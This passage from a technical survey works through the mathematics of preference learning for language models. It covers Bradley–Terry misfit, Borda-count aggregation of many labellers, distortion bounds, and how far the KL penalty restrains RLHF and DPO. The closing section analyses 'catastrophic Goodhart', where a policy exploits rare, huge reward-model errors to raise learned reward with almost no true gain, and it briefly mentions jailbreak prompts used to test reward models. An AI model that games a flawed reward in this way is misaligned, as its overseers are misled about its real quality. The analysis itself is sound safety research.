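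The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, and their typical error fell from about 0.25 to 0.10 or less. The average error of the predicted preferences fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the Bradley–Terry data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points on the other data. The researchers chose the size of the misfit themselves, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but does not show how much it matters for human labels.

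### When the data guarantee a Bradley–Terry model

The way a developer assembles the pairs can be enough to make the Bradley–Terry model hold. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are statistically independent, a condition they call positive–negative conditional independence. A developer could satisfy it by sampling every preferred response from a strong model and, separately, every rejected response from a weak one.

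For example, suppose the strong model produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the weak model produces them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A record with a preferred to b has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and one with b preferred to a has probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the odds of a over b are 0.15/0.06 = 2.5. The odds of b over c are also 2.5. The odds of a over c are 0.25/0.04 = 6.25, which equals 2.5 × 2.5, as Bradley–Terry requires.

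The score of a response in such data is log(p₊/p₋), where p₊ is its probability under the source of preferred responses and p₋ is its probability under the source of rejected ones. This has the same form as DPO's implicit reward. It measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to produce the response, which may differ from how much people like it. A perfect fit to Bradley–Terry therefore doesn't prove that the scores measure anything useful.

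Pukdee and colleagues also suggest using the condition as a diagnostic. They warn that Bradley–Terry may be wrong for data in which a writer produces each preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two responses are then strongly dependent.

The warning is reasonable, but dependence is weak evidence of a misfit. Independence is sufficient for Bradley–Terry, not necessary. Even if a labeller's choices between two samples from a single model follow Bradley–Terry exactly, the preferred and rejected responses will usually be dependent, because a mediocre response is more likely to win when its rival is poor. Edited pairs may even fit perfectly for a trivial reason. If labellers only compare a response with its own edited version, the comparisons form no loops, so they cannot violate the model's consistency condition on three responses.

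### How much error is unavoidable

Wills and colleagues use the triangle condition to measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. They draw three responses to a prompt at random, add up the log-odds around the triangle, and square the sum. The triangle-curl is the average of this square over prompts and triples. It is zero exactly when preferences follow the model.

They use it to bound the excess loss, which is a model's Bradley–Terry loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability for every pair. The derivation begins by giving each response a score equal to its average log-odds against a random rival. No other scores have differences closer to the true log-odds in squared error. (The same average appeared in the ΨPO objective of Azar and colleagues when Ψ was the log-odds.)

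What remains is the part of the log-odds that no score can express. Wills and colleagues show that its mean square is exactly one third of the triangle-curl. To convert this into a loss, they use the fact that the second derivative of the logistic loss is never more than 1/4, so an error of e in the log-odds costs at most e²/8. Multiplying the two factors gives an upper bound:

lowest excess loss ≤ (error from a limited class of scores)/8 + triangle-curl/24.

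Here the first error is the mean squared difference between the gaps that the model class can produce and the gaps between the average log-odds scores. It is zero if the class contains those scores.

The lower bound is δ²/6 times the triangle-curl. It also requires that every true preference and every prediction the model can make lie between δ and 1 − δ, because the logistic curve is almost flat near 0% and 100%, where a large error in the log-odds may change the predicted probability very little.

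The table applies both bounds to the earlier examples, with responses drawn independently and with equal probability, as the theorem assumes. One draw in three then pairs a response with itself and adds no excess loss, so the lowest excess loss for the cycle is 0.038, two-thirds of the difference between 0.693 and 0.637.

| | Two-thirds cycle | Ordered example (70%, 70%, 75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum round the triangle | 2.08 | 0.60 |
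| Triangle-curl | 0.96 | 0.079 |
| Lower bound | 0.018 (δ just under 1/3) | 0.0005 (δ = 0.2) |
| Lowest excess loss | 0.038 | 0.0027 |
| Upper bound | 0.040 | 0.0033 |

The upper bound is close to the true value in both cases. The lower bound is looser, and it becomes very weak when some preferences are one-sided. If people prefer one response to another 99% of the time, δ must be below 0.01, so the lower bound is less than 1/60,000 of the triangle-curl.

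Both bounds also assume that the order in which labellers see the responses makes no difference, and that the log-odds have a finite mean square, which excludes pairs on which everyone agrees.

### Why a larger network does not help

A larger network can reduce only the error that comes from the limited set of scores it can represent. A network of any size still gives each response a single number, and the differences between those numbers sum to zero around every triangle of responses. Wills and colleagues prove for a standard type of neural network that the first term of the upper bound shrinks towards zero as the network grows, while the triangle-curl term stays the same. More data can't remove the triangle-curl term either, since the finite-sample version of the bound only adds terms for sampling error.

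The theorem gives little indication of how large a network would need to be in practice. Even for the smoothest scores it covers, halving the first term requires multiplying the product of depth and width by 2^(d/4), where d is the number of input dimensions. With 100 dimensions, this is a factor of about 34 million, though real networks may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

To prove the lower bound, Wills and colleagues have to restrict the network's scores to a fixed range, because otherwise its predictions could come arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%. The error can remain even without this restriction. In the two-thirds cycle, the lowest excess loss that any scores can achieve is 0.038.

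Although the paper is about DPO, its theorem on when suitable scores exist involves no policy or loss, so it applies to any method that compares responses by the difference of their scores, including reward models. The bounds on excess loss also apply to reward models because they use the same logistic loss. Avoiding the triangle condition requires a different kind of preference model, such as one that takes both responses together as input.

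Scores can rank every pair correctly and still have a positive excess loss. The best-fitting scores in the ordered example do, so a more flexible model could improve the predicted probabilities but not the ranking.

In the cycle, the scores with the lowest loss are less accurate than an arbitrary ranking. They give a, b and c the same score, so they agree with the labellers 50% of the time if a tie counts as half right. The ranking a, b, c would agree 56% of the time, because it matches the majority on two of the three pairs. A predictor not limited to scores could reach 67%.

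Wills and colleagues give a general inequality: the shortfall in accuracy is at most the square root of twice the excess loss. In the cycle, the excess loss on pairs of different responses is 0.057, so the shortfall can be at most 34 percentage points, and it is actually 17.

For DPO, accuracy here means how often the trained policy gives the preferred response a higher probability, relative to the other response, than the reference policy does. Wills and colleagues call this contextual preference accuracy. A policy can score well on it even when both responses become less likely, so a high score doesn't show that the policy writes better responses.

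These results don't yet provide a way to measure the size of the problem in an ordinary preference dataset. Wills and colleagues ran no experiments and leave a method for estimating triangle-curl to future work. Estimating it directly would require repeated judgements of all three pairs in many triangles, but many datasets have only one label for each pair.

### What the model can distinguish

A reward model's final layer computes a score from a list of numbers, the model's internal representation of the response. Two responses with the same representation receive the same score, so the score can reflect only differences that the representation preserves.

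Dong and colleagues split the excess loss of any such reward model into exactly two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical. It is the KL divergence from people's true preferences to the averages of those preferences over all responses that share a representation. The agreement cost is the KL divergence from these averages to the model's predictions, and it includes any disagreement that no set of scores can reconcile.

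They illustrate the split with the two-thirds cycle. Suppose two yes-or-no features describe the responses: a has only the first feature, b has only the second, and c has both. If the representation records only the first feature, a and c look identical. People prefer a to b two-thirds of the time and c to b one-third of the time, so the average preference over b is 50%. The other averages are also 50%, so equal scores match them all perfectly. The embedding loss is 0.038 and the agreement cost is zero.

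If the representation includes both features, it distinguishes all three responses and the embedding loss is zero. But the cycle is now visible, and the lowest possible agreement loss is 0.038. The total loss is the same as before, but all of it is now agreement loss instead of embedding loss.

Dong and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the total. It combines twice the mean squared error that the representation causes in the preference probabilities with a term for how often three random responses form a cycle. As the representation becomes richer, the error cannot rise, but the guaranteed amount of cycling cannot fall. They conclude that both very poor and very rich representations can be suboptimal.

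However, if the richer representation contains everything in the poorer one, the final layer can still produce any scores it could before, so the lowest achievable total loss can't increase. At the scores that minimise this total, the agreement loss may rise, but the embedding loss must fall by at least as much. A richer representation can do harm only if something prevents the final layer from reaching those scores, such as too little data, incomplete training or a limit on the scores.

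The theorem does require that a prediction be no more one-sided than the averaged preference for the same pair. Dong and colleagues describe this condition as mild, but the best fit in the ordered example violates it, predicting a 79% preference for a over c when the limit is 75%.

The same split applies to DPO, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score. The implicit reward is a sum of one term per token, but Dong and colleagues show that this does not restrict it further, as long as the representation preserves which opening tokens two responses share.

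The lower bound for DPO has a factor of 8 where the bound for reward models has 2. The 8 must be a mistake, because if the true preference is 60% and the average is 50%, the KL divergence is only 0.020, but 8 times the squared difference is 0.08. The bound holds with a factor of 2, so the error doesn't affect the overall argument.

Training the representation and the reward together may not find the best balance. Dong and colleagues analyse a procedure that repeatedly fits a reward and then shifts the distribution of responses towards those with higher rewards. Neither the representation error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall, and the procedure can settle only when the reward is constant across responses. In ten rounds on synthetic data, the total excess loss rose. However, each round starts from the latest distribution and uses no fixed reference policy. With a KL penalty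 towards a fixed reference, training can settle at a policy whose reward still distinguishes between responses.

### Experiments on the representation trade-off

Dong and colleagues measured the two parts of the loss on four sets of preferences. The first was synthetic, with several types of annotator who each followed Bradley–Terry but had partly conflicting tastes. The other three were Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). They represented the real items with pretrained sentence encoders, varied the number of dimensions, and fitted one score to each group of items with the same representation.

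On all four datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number. In the synthetic data, each larger representation contained the smaller ones, so the total could not have risen again if the scores had been fully fitted. Incomplete fitting is a likely explanation for the rise, since the researchers used gradient descent with shrinking steps.

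The DPO results are harder to interpret because the researchers averaged a fixed policy's implicit rewards within each group instead of training a policy for each representation. They did not refit these averages to the preferences as the groups became smaller, so the total loss can rise even if DPO training would have lowered it. The results describe how one policy's loss divides into two parts, but they don't test whether DPO works worse with a richer representation.

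Of the four datasets, only MT-Bench contains text from language models. The pairwise preferences in Jester and Sushi come from each person's ratings or ranking, which cannot contain a cycle. Any cycles in those two datasets must therefore result from combining different people's preferences.

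## Mathematical results on fitting one score to many people

Even if every labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, their combined labels may not. Each labeller's preference probability is a logistic function of the difference between two scores, but combining the labels averages these probabilities, and the averages generally can't be written as logistic functions of differences within a single set of scores.

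Suppose half the labellers score responses a, b and c at 8, 4 and 0, and the other half are indifferent between all three. The first half prefer a to b 98% of the time and the second half 50%, so the pooled rate is 74%. The pooled rate is also 74% for b over c, and 75% for a over c. By the triangle condition, a single set of scores that gives 74% for both neighbouring pairs must give 89% for a over c.

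Pooling can also create a cycle that no single group has. If three equal groups rank the responses abc, bca and cab, with a score gap of 5 between neighbours, the pooled preferences favour a over b, b over c, and c over a, each 66% of the time.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or instructions. Instructions are hidden context when, for example, a developer merges labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness.

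### The 60/40 example

With only two responses, the pooled labels always fit Bradley–Terry, because every preference rate corresponds to some score gap. That gap can still misrepresent people's preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit, and 40% prefer B to A by 5 units. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units.

If each person always picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the labels and gets the higher score, although B has the higher average utility.

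If people choose with logistic noise, A's share of the labels is

0.6 × σ(1) + 0.4 × σ(−5) = 0.439 + 0.003 = 0.441.

B now wins about 56% of the labels. The noise helps because people with a weak preference for A often pick B, while people with a strong preference for B almost never pick A. B gets the higher score, but by only 0.24 instead of 1.4. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often and β is 1, the trained policy gives B 56% of the time, compared with 80% for a policy trained on the true average utilities.

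If the minority preferred B by 50 units instead of 5, B's average lead would grow to 19.4 units, but its share of the labels would rise only from 55.9% to 56.1%. RLHF and DPO fit the same labels with the same loss, so both understate B's lead.

Averaging people's scores also assumes that a one-point gap means the same for everyone. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between two options' scores reflects how consistently a person chooses between them, and a gap of 5 means they pick the higher-scored option 99.3% of the time. A careless labeller will therefore seem to have weak preferences, however strongly they feel.

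### The fitted ranking follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks responses in the same order as a Borda count. In a Borda count election, voters rank the candidates, and a candidate earns a point each time a voter places it above a rival. The equivalent score for a response is the average rate at which it beats the others.

When one response's score rises slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the difference between that response's predicted and actual average win rates. The two rates are therefore equal for every response at the minimum. The predicted rate always rises with the score, so a response with a higher score also has a higher actual average win rate. In a symmetrical cycle, every response wins half its comparisons on average, so they all get the same score.

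The proof assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and scores that can take any value. It also adds a small penalty on large scores so that a minimum always exists. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) relaxes the condition on frequencies. It lets the developer draw both responses independently from any fixed distribution, and its Borda count weights each rival response by how often it appears. The paper also proves the result for DPO, where the ratio π/π_ref follows the Borda order.

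The Borda winner may not be the response that most people prefer. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others head-to-head, by three votes to two. But red has the highest Borda score, with 7 against 6 for blue and 2 for green. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes predicts that red is preferred to blue 58% of the time, when the true rate is 40%.

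If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this conflict cannot arise, because the response with the highest reward beats every other response. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that RLHF without a KL penalty finds the Condorcet winner in that case but may miss it otherwise.

The Borda count also gives labellers a reason to lie. If the three people who like blue best claimed to prefer green to red, the scores would be 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, and blue would win.

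Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed on synthetic data that learned scores follow the Borda count closely. They also trained reward models on a dataset in which half the labels reflect helpfulness and half harmlessness, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a model. The reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts, compared with 3.7% for the one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the one trained on both. Almost any way of combining the two sets of labels would give a figure in between, so this experiment shows that hidden context matters but does not test the Borda result.

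### Adding or resampling responses can change the ranking

In the colour example, comparisons with green determine whether red or blue scores highest, although green is nobody's favourite. If labellers only compared red with blue, blue would win 60% of the comparisons and score higher. Adding comparisons with green can put red ahead, because everyone prefers red to green, while only 60% prefer blue to green. If the developer samples the colours independently, red scores higher than blue when green makes up more than 20% of the samples, and lower when it makes up less.

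Shirali and colleagues give an example in which each labeller follows Bradley–Terry. Half score responses x, y and z at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half score them at 3, 9 and 4. Response y has the highest average score, at 5, compared with 4.5 for x. If z makes up 2% of the sampled responses and x and y share the rest equally, DPO ranks y above x, but if z makes up 4%, it ranks x above y. More data would not help, since the calculation assumes unlimited labels. Such a small change in sampling can reverse the ranking because the labellers are almost evenly split, with 49.8% preferring x and 50.2% preferring y.

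To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated the scores of different political groups from their answers to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. They found 306 questions (20%) where some change in the sampling frequencies would alter the Borda ranking of the answers, including 136 where it would alter the top answer. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability away from equal frequencies would be enough to alter the ranking. However, respondents chose from a list of answers instead of comparing pairs, so the figures depend on the model used to turn their choices into scores.

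### Anonymous labels do not determine average utility

Changing the loss function would not recover the average utilities, because the labels do not contain enough information. In the 60/40 example with logistic noise, A gets 44.1% of the labels and B is better on average by 1.4 units. Now suppose that 10% of people prefer A by 50 units and 90% prefer B by about 0.49 units. A still gets 44.1% of the labels, but A is better on average by 4.6 units. If each label comes from a different, anonymous person, no training method can distinguish the two populations.

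Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this impossibility for people who choose without noise, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous preference model, including Bradley–Terry. The consequences could be serious for minorities with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on the users' labels makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for those who need it.

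Strong opposing preferences can also cancel out. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly prefer long summaries, one third strongly prefer short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average utility, but DPO narrowly ranks medium ones first, since they win just 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative. The larger problem is that the labels barely reflect how strongly the first two groups feel.

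### Distortion: how much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the average utility of the best policy divided by that of the policy the method learns, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means that people might get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

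In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the person prefers x to y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))). The number s measures how consistently people choose. If they prefer the best possible response to the worst 99% of the time, s is about 4.6. The bounds depend on

D = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)),

which is about 2.34 when s is 4.6. D is the slope of the logistic curve at zero divided by its average slope between 0 and s, so it measures how far the curve is from a straight line. If the curve were straight, average preference rates would reveal average utilities.

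The table gives the bounds for unlimited data. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time.

| | RLHF and DPO | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No KL constraint | At most D², and at least about s when s is large | D |
| KL constraint | At least exponential in s | D |
| KL constraint, with the two responses in a pair sampled in a correlated way | No limit | D |

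At s = 4.6 without a KL constraint, Nash learning is therefore guaranteed at least 43% of the best average utility, compared with 18% for RLHF and DPO.

No method can guarantee better than D if each person labels only one pair. For example, suppose that 2.3% of people value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.7% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. With s = 4.6, every response beats every other response 50% of the time. The average utility of a is 2.34 times that of any alternative, but the labels can't be used to tell a from the others. If each person labels several pairs, correlations between their answers might reveal a, so the lower bound then applies only to methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other.

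The KL constraint makes things worse for RLHF because it can rule out the response that the labels describe best. Here is a small version of Gölz and colleagues' construction, again with s = 4.6:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 96% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Rate of wins against c | 4.6% | 4.9% | – |

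Suppose c appears in the data 200 times as often as a or b. Almost all comparisons involving a or b are then against c. Because b does slightly better than a in these comparisons, it gets a higher score, even though people prefer a to b 70% of the time. Without a KL constraint this would not matter, because RLHF would choose c. But if the reference policy almost never produces c, a KL limit of log 2 leaves a choice between a and b. RLHF then puts almost all the probability on b, which has about a fifth of the average utility of a.

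This example uses a hard limit on the KL divergence, while developers normally use a penalty. Gölz and colleagues prove that any policy trained with a penalty is also optimal for some limit, so their upper bounds also apply to training with a penalty. But b's score is only about 0.03 higher than a's, so with a penalty of β = 0.1, RLHF would give b only about 58% of the time, and the loss would be smaller.

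The construction also requires the responses in the data to be very different from those the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the compared responses come from the reference policy, and they don't estimate how often real populations resemble their worst cases. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a later paper titled *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, so how well RLHF performs is in dispute.

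### Collecting more information about labellers

Shirali and colleagues aim to maximise the average reward across types of user. They argue that preferences determine each type's rewards only up to an added constant, so adding 5 to all of one type's rewards shouldn't change the combined ranking. Only weighted sums of the rewards meet this requirement, which rules out, for example, maximising the reward of the worst-off type.

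They then ask how much a developer needs to know about the labellers to reach this goal. Even two labels from the same person help, because they allow the developer to estimate how much people's reward gaps vary. Standard DPO in effect replaces the average of people's logistic probabilities with the logistic of their average reward gap. Shirali and colleagues add a correction based on the variance:

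average of σ(gap) ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap.

In a small simulation with three types of user, standard DPO produced a compromise that no longer reflected the strongest preferences, and this correction moved it towards the policy with the best average reward. The approximation is rough when disagreement is large. In the 60/40 example, A's true share is 44%, but the uncorrected formula gives 20% and the corrected formula gives 61%.

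One method recovers the average reward gap between two responses exactly if a representative of every type labels every pair. It keeps only the pairs on which all the representatives agree. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that they all choose A instead of all choosing B are the product of their individual odds, so the log-odds are the sum of their reward gaps. Dividing by the number of types gives the average gap.

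This method may discard most labels. Suppose five representatives stand for the 60/40 population, three who prefer A by 1 and two who prefer B by 5. All five agree only 1.9% of the time. When they do, the log-odds that they chose B are 7, and dividing by 5 gives the correct gap of 1.4.

Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods can't avoid this waste. With more than three types, any DPO-style loss that reaches the right policy with unlimited data must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities of the policy and the reference policy. It doesn't cover training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores, and using the average to relabel the data for DPO. That approach can use all the labels, but the developer must know each labeller's type and train several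 reward models.

Shirali and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on preferences from three simulated types of user who liked responses of different lengths. When each label came from a random type, DPO's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs. Agreement was 71.7% when they resampled the three types' preferences for each pair until all three agreed, and used only those unanimous labels. This required more labels per pair, so the comparison does not show how the two approaches would perform with the same total number of labels.

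### When the fitted ranking respects majorities

The results on average utility treat strong preferences as more important than weak ones. Another standard is to respect majorities. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, test IPO against three axioms of this kind. One requires a Condorcet winner to get the highest probability. Another extends this to the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. The last requires the policy to preserve the majority's ranking whenever there is one. (They assume a uniform reference policy; otherwise the axioms apply to the ratio π/π_ref.)

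For any fixed sampling distribution, some set of preferences makes IPO violate each axiom. If the developer can adapt the sampling to the preferences, there is always a distribution for which IPO ranks a Condorcet winner or the Smith set at the top. In the colour example, sampling green less than 20% of the time is enough. But for some preferences, no sampling distribution preserves the majority's full ranking.

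These ranking results also apply to DPO when a finite optimum exists. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO's optimal policy, like IPO's, orders responses by their average win rate, weighted by the sampling distribution. The two methods may still differ in how strongly they favour the top response.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works well in practice if it violates almost all the basic axioms of social choice. They answer that it respects majorities under mild conditions. Dong and colleagues summarise the main condition as a single evaluator for each comparison, and many preference datasets have one label per pair.

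With one label per pair, every recorded win rate is 0% or 100%, so the Borda count is the number of rivals a response beats. If the labels contain no cycle, this count puts the responses in the recorded order. The scores have no finite optimum, but a small penalty on large scores gives them one without changing the ranking.

However, the majority on each pair is then just one person's choice. Suppose a different random person from the colour example labels each pair. Red beats both other colours 40% of the time, blue does so only 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24%. RLHF can follow these labels perfectly and still miss what most people want. A reward model also learns from many similar prompts, so in practice it may average many people's judgements, and the Borda result would then apply again.

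Chen and colleagues identify a condition that does not depend on the number of labels. Preferences are strongly transitive if, whenever people prefer a to b and b to c, they prefer a to c at least as strongly as either a to b or b to c. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every rival, so its average win rate is at least as high regardless of the sampling. The 74–74–75 example meets this condition, and fitting ranks its responses correctly even though the preferences violate Bradley–Terry. The colour example fails the condition because people prefer blue to red and red to green, but prefer blue to green less strongly than red to green.

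The other favourable results have the same basis. Preferences that follow Bradley–Terry are strongly transitive, and so are single labels without cycles. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted ranking matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response (with a mild condition on the distribution's shape). Under these conditions, the response with the higher average utility does at least as well against every rival. The assumption of a shared distribution fails when some responses are much more divisive than others, as in the Pell Grant example.

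Restricting the scores can cause further problems. With unrestricted scores, the Borda order always satisfies Pareto optimality, which means that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that rewards linear in a fixed set of features cannot always reproduce the Borda order, and finds that Bradley–Terry fitting can then fail basic axioms.

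Respecting the majority and maximising average utility are also different goals. In the 60/40 example, when people choose without noise, the majority chooses A but B has the higher average utility, so no method can meet both goals.

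## Mathematical results on what the KL penalty guarantees

The KL penalty determines how far the policy will move to raise the score that a method fits to people's preferences. Developers rely on the penalty to limit the damage when that score is wrong, but the protection it offers depends on the labels, the reward model's errors and the choice of β.

### The case for the penalty

Without a KL penalty, the best policy gives the highest-scoring response every time. Even with a perfect reward, a model asked for a poem about the sea would write the same poem for everyone. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They list many projects, from translation to story generation, in which training on reward alone made the text less fluent or more repetitive.

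The KL penalty makes the optimum unique and preserves some of the reference policy's variety. If two responses tie for the highest reward, the optimal policy produces them in the same ratio as the reference policy does, whereas without the penalty any mixture of the two is optimal. The penalty also ensures that the optimal policy never produces a response the reference policy never produces, but this is a weak guarantee for language models because they give every text a nonzero probability.

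Korbak and colleagues also use Bayes' rule to explain why the penalty takes this form. The rule multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for the best policy, π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, does the same, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that β sets the strength of the update. A large β makes the update modest, while a very small β makes the reward almost conclusive evidence.

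Evidence can also be a yes or no, such as whether a response is free of swearing. The updated policy is then the reference policy with all responses that contain swearing removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. If 2% of the reference policy's responses contain swearing, the updated policy's KL divergence from it is only −log 0.98, or about 0.02 nats.

The derivation of π* showed that the KL-regularised objective equals a constant minus β times the policy's divergence from π*. Maximising it is therefore a form of variational inference, which approximates a distribution that is impractical to compute. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states, and notes that this is the standard justification for variational inference. This Bayesian interpretation applies to both RLHF and DPO because they share the optimum π*.

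It separates the risk that π* is a bad target from the risk that training fails to reach it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't determine which β a developer should use, and that it doesn't yet explain why average reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

The formula for π* gives this pattern in the simple case where rewards under the reference policy are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The optimal policy then gains s²/β in reward at a KL divergence of s²/(2β²), so the gain is s√(2 × KL). This result covers only the optimal policies for different values of β, so it doesn't explain why a policy should follow the same curve during training.

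### Near-certain preferences overwhelm the penalty

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an 80% preference for one response over another corresponds to a reward gap of 1.4. The gap rises to 4.6 for 99% and 9.2 for 99.99%, and becomes infinite if everyone prefers the same response. Azar and colleagues point out that when the gap is infinite, the best policy never gives the rejected response, whatever the value of β.

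Small samples of people often agree unanimously, even though people as a whole rarely do. If 80% of people prefer a response, five labellers will all choose it 33% of the time (0.8⁵), and three will all choose it 51% of the time. A single label is always unanimous, so in a dataset with one label per pair, only comparisons with other responses or similar prompts can keep the fitted reward gaps finite.

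IPO avoids this by maximising average win rates instead of log-odds. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty can never face a difference of more than 1. Suppose that there are two responses, everyone prefers the first, and both the reference policy and the sampling are even. This is how often the best policy gives the preferred response:

| β | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
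| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |

In training, IPO minimises a squared error. For a record with preferred response w and rejected response l, the loss is

( log(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − log(π(l)/π_ref(l)) − 1/(2β) )².

Each record therefore has a finite target, and the loss rises again if the policy overshoots it. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, which means multiplying the preferred response's likelihood relative to the rejected one by e⁵, or about 148. If 80% of labels favour one response, 80% of the records have a target of 5 and 20% have a target of −5. The loss is lowest at their average, 3, which is a factor of about 20. If a sample of five labels happens to be unanimous, this factor rises only to 148, whereas DPO's factor would become infinite.

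Comparing IPO and DPO at the same β exaggerates the difference between them, because win rates vary less than log-odds. For weak preferences between two equally sampled responses, IPO behaves like DPO with a β four times as large. But when the labels are unanimous, DPO has no finite target at any value of β.

Azar and colleagues illustrate this with bandit problems, which have a single prompt and a few possible responses. In one, they trained policies with DPO and IPO on three records that ranked a above b, b above c, and a above c. The trained DPO policy always chose a, for every β they tried, while the IPO policy stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. With a uniform reference policy, the IPO loss is lowest when the probabilities of a, b and c are 45%, 32% and 23% for β = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% for β = 0.1.

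Another problem concerns a response that never wins a comparison. DPO reduced its probability to zero regardless of β, while IPO reduced it gradually as β fell. Azar and colleagues expect this case to be common in real data, where many responses appear only once. (The dataset they print for this problem has no comparison involving that response, in which case neither loss would change its probability. A record must be missing.)

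Their last example is less convincing. Response 1 beats response 2 in 99% of comparisons but loses 75% of the time to each of responses 3 and 4. Response 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, they report that IPO chooses response 4 and DPO chooses response 1. But if labellers compare all pairs equally often, DPO's optimum ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 75% for response 4 and about 50% for response 1. DPO's choice must therefore come from uneven sampling or incomplete training.

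When labels unanimously prefer one response to another, neither RLHF nor DPO has a finite optimum. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps reward gaps finite and allows the KL penalty to restrain the policy. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, so it has to rely on measures such as stopping training early. The argument is plausible, but their experiments don't include RLHF.

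### Rare but enormous reward errors

An error in the reward model can also make the learned reward very high. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is a response's true utility and X is the reward model's error. Whether the KL penalty limits the damage depends on how common very large errors are.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. One example is a power law in which this probability is 1/x³. Suppose the learned rewards of the reference policy's responses follow this law. Choose a high threshold t, and scale up the probability of all responses with rewards above t until their total probability is 10/t. Since each of these responses has a reward of at least t, together they contribute at least 10 to the average reward.

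The KL divergence of the new policy is about

(10/t) × log( (10/t) / P(reward > t) ).

With a power law, the logarithm grows much more slowly than the fraction 10/t shrinks as t increases, so the divergence tends to zero. With an exponential tail, where the probability of exceeding x is e^(−x), the logarithm grows about as fast as 10/t shrinks, so the divergence does not tend to zero.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t in the new policy | KL divergence, power law | KL divergence, exponential tail |
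|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average learned reward rises by about 15 with the power law and 10 with the exponential tail. If the true utility V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no divergence from the reference has almost the same average utility as the reference. The policy in the last row of the power-law column therefore has a much higher average learned reward than the reference, but a negligible KL divergence from it and almost no gain in true utility. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that a language model generating one token at a time can implement such a policy.

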